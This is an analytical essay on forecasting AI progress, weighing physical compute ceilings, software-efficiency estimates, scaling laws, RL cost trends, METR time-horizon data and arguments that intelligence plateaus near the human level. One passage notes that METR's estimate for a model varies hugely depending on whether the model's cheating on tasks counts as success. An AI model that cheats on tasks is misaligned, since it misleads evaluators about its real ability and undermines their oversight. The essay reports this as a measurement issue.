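To an outside observer, the laptop would appear to have a temperature of about a billion degrees. Lloyd put it 40 orders of magnitude ahead of the computers of 2000 and calculated that closing the gap would take 250 years of Moore's law, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last. He wrote that it was an open question whether anyone could make matter compute under such conditions.

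Nick Bostrom used a somewhat less extreme machine in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He took a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. By his figures for the brain, this computer could reproduce the mental life of everyone who has ever lived in a small fraction of a second. His argument requires only that a very advanced civilisation would have computing power to spare, so it hardly matters if the estimate is a million times too high.

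Even Lloyd's laptop would need about 6 × 10^61 years to run Shannon's chess program, which checks every line of play, at one line per operation. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 without checking every line, and a phone can now do the same. A physical limit on one method of doing a task doesn't show whether another method can do it. Stiefel and Coggan overlooked this in their argument about simulating brains.

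### Twelve orders of magnitude for software

More than half of Forethought's total on Earth comes from better software, which it thinks could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Five of these come from a comparison with how people learn:

10^29 FLOP to train GPT-6 ÷ 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime of learning = 10^5

The figure for a lifetime is Cotra's, 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds. GPT-6 didn't exist in March 2025, so Forethought guessed its figure by assuming that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would be the same as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It also assumed that each of GPT-6's computations would be about as useful as one of a person's, though it acknowledged that they might be more or less useful. On these assumptions, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-6.

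The rest of the estimate relies on judgement. Forethought argues that people are far from the best possible learners. A brain gets very little training for its size, people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they study could be better. Brains also have to fit biological constraints and share ideas through language, and evolution found their algorithms by blind search. Drawing on estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these limitations, which brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

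These are decent reasons to think that software could be more efficient than the brain, but they don't establish whether the gain would be a factor of 10,000 or ten billion. The Landauer limit follows from a law of thermodynamics and a constant known to many digits, while no law sets the least computation a mind needs to learn something. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, but putting both kinds of number in the same bar chart makes it easy to forget how different they are.

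The comparison also excludes the work of finding the software. A baby is born with rules for learning that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the 10^24 FLOP doesn't include that search. AI researchers would have to find rules that are at least as good. Good methods might be easy to find, but we can't infer that from the fact that they exist.

### What GPT-6 probably took to train

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 makes it possible to check Forethought's guess. OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP figure, but *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), reports that OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, said pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at a data centre in Texas. That made it OpenAI's largest training run so far.

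Suppose these were chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each at a precision often used for training, and that they achieved 40% of this in practice:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP/s

At that rate, 10^29 FLOP would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that large training runs last between two and nine months. A run of that length would use between 5 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so GPT-6 probably took roughly 10^27. The chip type and the 40% are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would raise the estimate by a factor of 100.

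Forethought had extended a pattern that was about to break. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more computation for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, until GPT-5. By then developers had found ways to train models to reason after the main training run, and these gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that the old pattern would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 therefore seems to have used about as much as people once expected of its predecessor. (Scott Alexander had warned, in Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, that a company might give the name GPT-6 to a model that wasn't a full generation ahead of GPT-5.)

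Other leading models seem to have used even less compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the strongest ones could still have used more.

If GPT-6 is about as capable as a person, the gap between its training and a human lifetime is three orders of magnitude, not five. If it is less capable, the gap is larger, because matching a person with the same methods would take more computation. The size of the gap therefore depends on how you rate GPT-6 against a person, which isn't a question about physics either.

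The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the AI company Magic reports that one of its models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, at predicting held-out code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. Training it took about 50 times fewer FLOP, which was around half the computation used to train GPT-3, or less than a fifth of a human lifetime's by Forethought's figure. So AI may already learn to predict text with less computation than a person does, while for running a company the gap could be huge or impossible to measure. Magic's result is good evidence that leading open models were far from the most efficient possible, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

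### Changing the inputs

Forethought adds three estimates to get 23 orders of magnitude: 12 for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, rounded to whole orders of magnitude.

| Change | Effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 took 10^27 FLOP and equals a person | −2 | 21 |
| The brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, not 10^15 | −2 | 21 |
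| The brain does 10^13 FLOP/s | +2 | 25 |
| Learning better than people do adds 4, not 7 | −3 | 20 |
| Learning better than people do adds 10 | +3 | 26 |
| Each FLOP erases 512 bits, not 10 | −2 | 21 |
| Chips improve only 200-fold | −4 | 19 |
| AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold but the supply doesn't grow | −3 | 20 |
| AI uses all the sun's light | +9 | 32 |

No change to a single assumption brings the total near zero. Nine orders of magnitude, or a billionfold increase in effective compute, remain even if GPT-6 took 10^27 FLOP, the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, learning better than people do adds only four orders of magnitude, chips improve 200-fold and the electricity supply stays as it is. Also leaving out the gain from learning better than people do reduces the total to five.

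The conclusion that there is a lot of room therefore holds for almost any choice of inputs, but the figure of 23 orders of magnitude depends on which inputs are chosen. Forethought uses separate totals for what it calls intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI at a rapid and accelerating rate. It estimates that an explosion driven by software alone could go 12 orders of magnitude, and that one that also involved better chips could go 18. The software-only case gets the most attention because it wouldn't have to wait for new factories. It is also the only case for which none of the evidence comes from physics.

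### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase

Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the comparison with engines and birds, imagined a faster computer for a different reason. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where OOM stands for order of magnitude, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to use the faster computers. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, and OpenAI used about the same for GPT-3, so in this scenario each could use about 10^35. Kokotajlo asks what they would build.

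Kokotajlo suggests five projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on the 30,000 games in the Steam library, then on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model almost a million times larger than GPT-3. Thousands of calls to it work together like the staff of an organisation, and the best-performing organisations survive to the next round.
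- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for this was 10^41 FLOP, so the designers have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for instance by making big brains cheap to run and rewarding animals that solve puzzles.
- Skunkworks designs machines by simulating them in a million times more detail, trying 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.
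- Neuromorph builds a rough simulated brain from a scan, runs it for a simulated year, and repeats this ten billion times with adjustments.

He then estimates a 90% chance that something in this world would be transformative AI. He says he would put it at 99% if he didn't allow for other people's views and for things he hadn't thought of.

The answer is your probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. Cotra had to estimate the same probability and put it at roughly 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that someone who says 80% and accepts the rest of Cotra's model should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. Two forecasters can therefore use the story to find where they disagree, which might otherwise take hours of searching through a spreadsheet.

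A low answer usually means that you think some essential idea is missing, and that researchers wouldn't find it even with a trillion times more computing power to experiment with. It could also mean that you expect data to run out, since the fairy doesn't supply any. A high answer is harder to interpret, because the requirement could be anywhere below 10^35 FLOP. One person might say 90% because 10^28 FLOP looks like plenty, and another because 10^34 looks just about enough. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, their dates are about six years apart. Asking the same question about a thousandfold and a millionfold increase would distinguish these two views.

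Kokotajlo's 99% also relies on having five projects, as if their failures were independent. Five independent projects with an even chance each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But most of these projects assume that a very large amount of training or search produces general ability, and if that is false they fail together. He describes the projects by the computation they use, and it is hard to know what that computation would achieve. Nobody knew in 2021, for example, whether a hundred million calls to GPT-7 would be enough to run a laboratory.

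A comment on the essay defends starting from an amount of computation and asking what could be done with it, because this makes better options easier to notice. People usually start by imagining an AI technology and work out how much computation it needs, which tacitly assumes that anyone with that much computation would use it that way. For example, a company with the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor would surely find a better use for it than simulating worms.

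Events since 2021 favour Kokotajlo's answer over Cotra's. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, training GPT-6 with 10^27 FLOP was equivalent to using about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is just under seven of the twelve orders of magnitude. AI is already helping to prove famous theorems, though it hasn't transformed the economy yet. The conversion also assumes that old methods with enough computation would have done as well as new ones, which Yudkowsky would dispute.

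### A ceiling is not a forecast

A computation of 10^35 FLOP would need 10^22 joules on chips that do 10^13 FLOP per joule. All the power stations in the United States could generate that much energy in about 260 years. With chips at Forethought's limit, the same power stations could supply the energy needed in 46 minutes. Both machines are physically possible, but we can't infer from this whether anyone will ever build the more efficient one, what it would cost, or whether it would take ten years or a thousand.

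A physical limit far above what a technology has achieved can have no effect on it for a long time. The speed record for crewed jets has stood since 1976, although the speed of light is about 300,000 times higher. The record has lasted because going faster became expensive and few customers wanted it, not because aircraft designers ran into a law of physics.

Estimating when a level of computing power will be available requires looking at things like building plans. For electricity, Epoch AI notes that companies had already discussed data centres of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and calculates that these could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The training run that Forethought had tentatively assigned to GPT-6 might therefore be feasible in about 2030. Epoch AI's calculation does not use the Landauer limit.

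Getting from effective compute to ability takes a further step. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI takes over AI research at a company trying to go as fast as possible. It rightly treats how much ability that would add as a separate question, because a model with a million times the effective compute isn't a million times as clever in any sense that anyone can define. Kokotajlo's story goes furthest towards answering that question because it describes what people might build, but it is still one person's intuition.

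### What a high ceiling can refute

The ceilings are still useful, because even a very rough bound can refute the claim that physics stops AI at about the human level. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and Forethought's limit for chips is 600,000 times higher. If that limit were 1,000 times too high, it would still leave room for chips about 600 times as efficient as the brain. This is a good reply to the "hard limit" in Stiefel and Coggan's early draft.

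The comparison per joule would fail if the brain did 10^21 FLOP/s, the highest serious estimate, because the brain's efficiency would then be slightly above the limit for ordinary FLOP. But a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a data centre that supplies its chips with 100 megawatts already does 10^21 FLOP/s, so we don't need an imagined computer to refute the claim that physics won't let a machine compute as much as a person.

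## How far measured trends in AI can be extended

Data centres can already do as much computation as the highest serious estimate for the brain, so how capable AI becomes depends on what developers can achieve with it. They can measure this by training models of different sizes, testing them and fitting a curve to the results. Forecasters can then extend the curve without knowing anything about neurons, but they have to assume that the trend will continue.

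### What a scaling law measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so better models have a lower loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of e^-2, or 13.5%.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training gets bigger. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

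loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 remains however large N and D get, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Each of the other terms roughly halves when its variable grows tenfold. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.00. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take 100 times the computation and have a loss of 1.85. The typical p would rise from 13.5% to 15.7%.

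You can't work out from those two percentages what the bigger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could get much better at algebra while its loss hardly changed. Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

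The largest models in the DeepMind fit had about 16 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has three trillion. Applying the formula to a model that size means assuming that the curve keeps its shape at nearly 200 times the largest size in the data and that there is enough fresh text to train on. Predicting abilities also requires assuming that a lower loss will keep bringing new ones. The formula doesn't guarantee any of these assumptions, so support for them has to come from experience.

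According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from doing roughly the same training with a million times more computation.

### Ord's case that scaling is becoming too expensive

By 2025 developers were getting many of their gains from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes whatever led to a right answer more likely. Such models also do better when they reason at greater length before answering, which takes more inference compute (the computation used to run a model). *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the gains from increasing RL training with those from increasing inference compute.

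Ord started from two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more RL. (If you take the percentages literally, you get about 4,300 times for o1 and 7,400 for its successor o3, which is close enough.)

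Ord then estimated how much more RL it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more compute for pretraining (the initial training on text). Other researchers had estimated that about 1,000 times more inference compute would give a similar improvement. Doubling the orders of magnitude as before, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute.

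RL had still been a bargain, because it started from almost nothing. The table shows why that couldn't last, counting pretraining as 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord calculated that a millionfold increase from there would take five years of the whole world's electricity. Developers could still let models reason for longer, but that costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas training is a one-off cost. Ord concluded that we may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

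Ord attributes the effect partly to how little information RL provides. A model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. One commenter objected that a constant shortage of information would shift the whole curve sideways without making it less steep. A better explanation is that attempts get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts. Ord agreed that the shortage of information could explain only part of the effect.

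### The replies, and what happened in 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but makes two objections. First, the evidence on RL is thin, since it comes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better RL methods can change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Second, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. A score of about 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

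Ord made a related argument in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) about the cost of an AI agent per hour of human work it replaces. He used a graph from METR to estimate that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour, the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. He estimated that o3 cost $350 per hour at its limit. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

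The method has a bigger problem. It divides the budget a model needs for its longest successes by a much shorter typical task length. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was only $1.29. Models near the limit of their ability cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share hasn't risen as they have improved. (Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, but that alone wouldn't hide a steep rise.)

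In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without very large jumps despite big increases in RL. That fitted Ord's view fairly well. Progress then sped up. In 2026 researchers gave GPT-6 Astra problems to answer without writing out any reasoning, so longer thinking could not explain its success. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the length of task it can do this way is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

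This is strong evidence that models are still getting better at thinking, not only thinking for longer. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods. Ord also told critics that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so results from 2026 can't settle whether he is right.

He was right that running AI would become a major expense. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, that would pay two and a half human engineers for an eight-hour day.

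### Forecasting from the length of tasks

Cotra had to use the brain to guess how much computation a human-level AI would need, because no AI in 2020 could do much of a professional's work. Forecasters can now extend trends in how much of that work AI can do. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

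Greenblatt calculated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, and every 135 days in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that they now double about every 3.6 months (110 days), and that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. To extend the trend, you calculate:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target length ÷ present length)

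Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which is about 20 months at the recent rate or 39 months at the historical one.

The current time horizon is quite uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and the human times for the long tasks are often guesses. As a result, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, has a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

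Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans has a fairly small effect on forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the recent doubling time, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though one possible bias was not tested.

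The same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier progress was easier than it looked, but models can now do tasks well over 30 minutes long, so this isn't a reason to expect a slowdown.

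The most serious weakness is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index, which adds some error, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

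If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI's performance on real work would trail its performance on the benchmark by about 18 months and improve just as fast. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make METR's trend less reliable for predicting performance on real work, because the delay would grow too.

### Benchmark indices, revenue and speed-up

Naam's estimates used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, gives each model an ability, and adjusts them all until this formula fits the results as well as possible:

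expected score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and it keeps rising when one test becomes too easy. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the index stood at about 161 in August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year, but no calculation shows what score would match an AI researcher's ability. The index also leaves out any ability that no benchmark tests.

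The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, had the same difficulty with task lengths. Its forecasters couldn't agree on what horizon would be long enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. So in 2026 they added two other methods. The one they prefer uses uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They assume that the extra speed, or uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate:

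months needed = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The table shows the result of this simple version and how it changes when you change one input at a time.

| Inputs | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 now | 33 |
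| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |

Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what the forecasters want to know, but it is hard to measure. In April 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated their own uplift at 4. An experiment by METR found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A constant exaggeration in the surveys wouldn't affect the trend much, but a growing one would make progress look faster than it is.

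The other new method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. Companies report revenue in dollars, so there is less room for wishful thinking about the number. However, revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research. The forecasters also still have to guess how much a company would earn when it had an Automated Coder.

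Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from task length, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose the inputs for all three estimates.

### A surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The AI Futures Project converted that share into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

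Even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier, and all of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

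Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method, keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. This is reasonable as a quick approach, but when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model is quite likely wrong, and the runs that remain come from its extreme tail. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

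The biggest single reason for the new dates is one estimate about one company, and it has a wide range. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

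### How earlier forecasts scored

Forecasts of this kind now have a short track record. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
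| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is far better than the record of the older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected. The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on what happened outside them. They mostly expected rapid progress, with half of them predicting machines that outdo people at every task by 2030, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. (The starting figure was out of date, which explains some of the error.)

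The results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Someone can agree with others about next year's benchmark scores and still think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing a worker.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others made longer-range predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Members of the group later graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 they put the figure at 70% to 90%.

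Their dates have moved more than this suggests. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that does a top engineer's coding had moved back to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, largely because they now thought task lengths were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. In November they moved them earlier again, to 2027, this time for a harder milestone.

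Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but dates that move by years within a few months, and in both directions, should have wide error margins. Most of the movement came from revised growth rates, and Cotra's 2020 error about algorithmic progress also concerned a growth rate.

Cotra has also been too cautious since then. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. Months before the end of the year, GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours.

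### Measuring research itself

OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring what these forecasts predict. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By this measure, the 50% horizon for research at OpenAI is about three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

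The success rate doubled in seven months, but it can't double twice more without exceeding 100%. It makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds of success, which rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at the same pace, agents would complete 90% of such tasks by early 2028. However, this projection rests on only two measurements, and researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The figures would understate progress if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well.

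Research also involves deciding which experiments to run, and some people expected AI to struggle with this for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill separately by having a fixed coding agent run the experiments, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Nobody could have predicted from an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s that AI would pass experts at choosing experiments before it could reliably finish an afternoon's work at OpenAI.

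METR's latest results show that AI is still behind in one kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of AI research skills. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing an efficient experiment is easier to practise than choosing a research question, because the experiment's result soon shows whether the choice was good, while it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

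Neither OpenAI's figures nor TasteVal measures how well AI would choose a research programme and pursue it for a year. Both cover only AI research, where most experiments run on computers and a model can try again within hours. A forecast about medicine or manufacturing would need measurements from those fields.

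## Arguments that ability levels off near the human range

The length of the tasks that AI can do might keep doubling for years, or it might soon stop growing. Several writers have argued that AI can't get far beyond people, or can't even catch up with them. They base their arguments on what intelligence is, how people acquire it or how research slows down, and one group offers a mathematical proof. Unlike the energy arguments, these don't depend on chips or electricity.

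### Kelly's many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly objects to the common picture of intelligence as a line, with a mouse near one end, Einstein further along and a superintelligence far beyond him. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order on such a line, and a squirrel can remember for years where thousands of acorns are, which no person could do. Kelly thinks that minds combine many separate abilities and that engineers who improve one have to give up some of another. He expects AI to beat us at many things but doesn't think any single AI will beat us at everything, just as no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, even after two centuries of industry.

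Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but we can't infer from this how capable AI can become. Machines took over most heavy work even though none of them could do everything a labourer does. The trade-off between abilities also looks weaker than he expected, at least for work with text, since one language model can write software, draft a contract and help prove a theorem. If an AI outdid people at every skill needed to run a company, it would hardly matter whether "smarter than humans" had an exact meaning.

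Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because every physical quantity we know of is finite and reason presumably is too. He asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We could be, but the existence of a maximum is no reason to expect it to be near us. For example, the highest temperature that makes sense in current physics is about 10^32 kelvin, far above the roughly 500 kelvin of a hot oven.

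There is some reason to think human intelligence is well below the maximum possible. Larger brains had drawbacks for our ancestors that engineers don't face, so evolution could have stopped far below that maximum. Our ancestors began to farm and build cities within about 300,000 years of evolving brains like ours, which is a short time for evolution. Nick Bostrom has argued that we are therefore more like the least intelligent species that could start a civilisation than the most intelligent one possible.

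The computer scientist Toby Walsh has asked why the human level should be special, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). He was criticising people who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly at about that level, but anyone who thinks progress will stop there has to answer the same question.

### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that the brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and never learned to read. People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. On this view, improving an AI's "brain" without changing its surroundings is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes,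 Chollet added that none of the billions of people who have lived has, working alone, designed an intelligence greater than their own.

Those billions of lives are much weaker evidence than they seem. Hardly any of those people tried to design an intelligence, and nearly all lived before computers existed. No single person has built an airliner from scratch either, but companies build them every week. An AI company can also run thousands of copies of a model and have them work together, so the ability of a single mind isn't the relevant limit.

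Yudkowsky answers Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that a mind needs some experience to become good at anything, but he doesn't think it necessarily needs a lot. People learned Go over centuries, from teachers and records of old games. AlphaGo Zero started without any of this and surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days.

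He also thinks we can learn little about what is possible from the differences between people, because we all have nearly the same brain. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 (2^10) would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination, so complicated new abilities have to spread one part at a time until almost everyone has them. Einstein therefore can't have had much mental machinery that other people lacked. An AI could be larger and faster than a human brain, and could also have a different design.

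Language models have since weakened Chollet's argument in a way he did not discuss. He was right that culture matters, but an AI can learn from it too. A model trained on a large share of everything people have written has had more exposure to human culture than any person. If developers only trained models to imitate text, a model might be expected to level off at the standard of the best writing it has read. But they also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model can find a method that nobody has written down.

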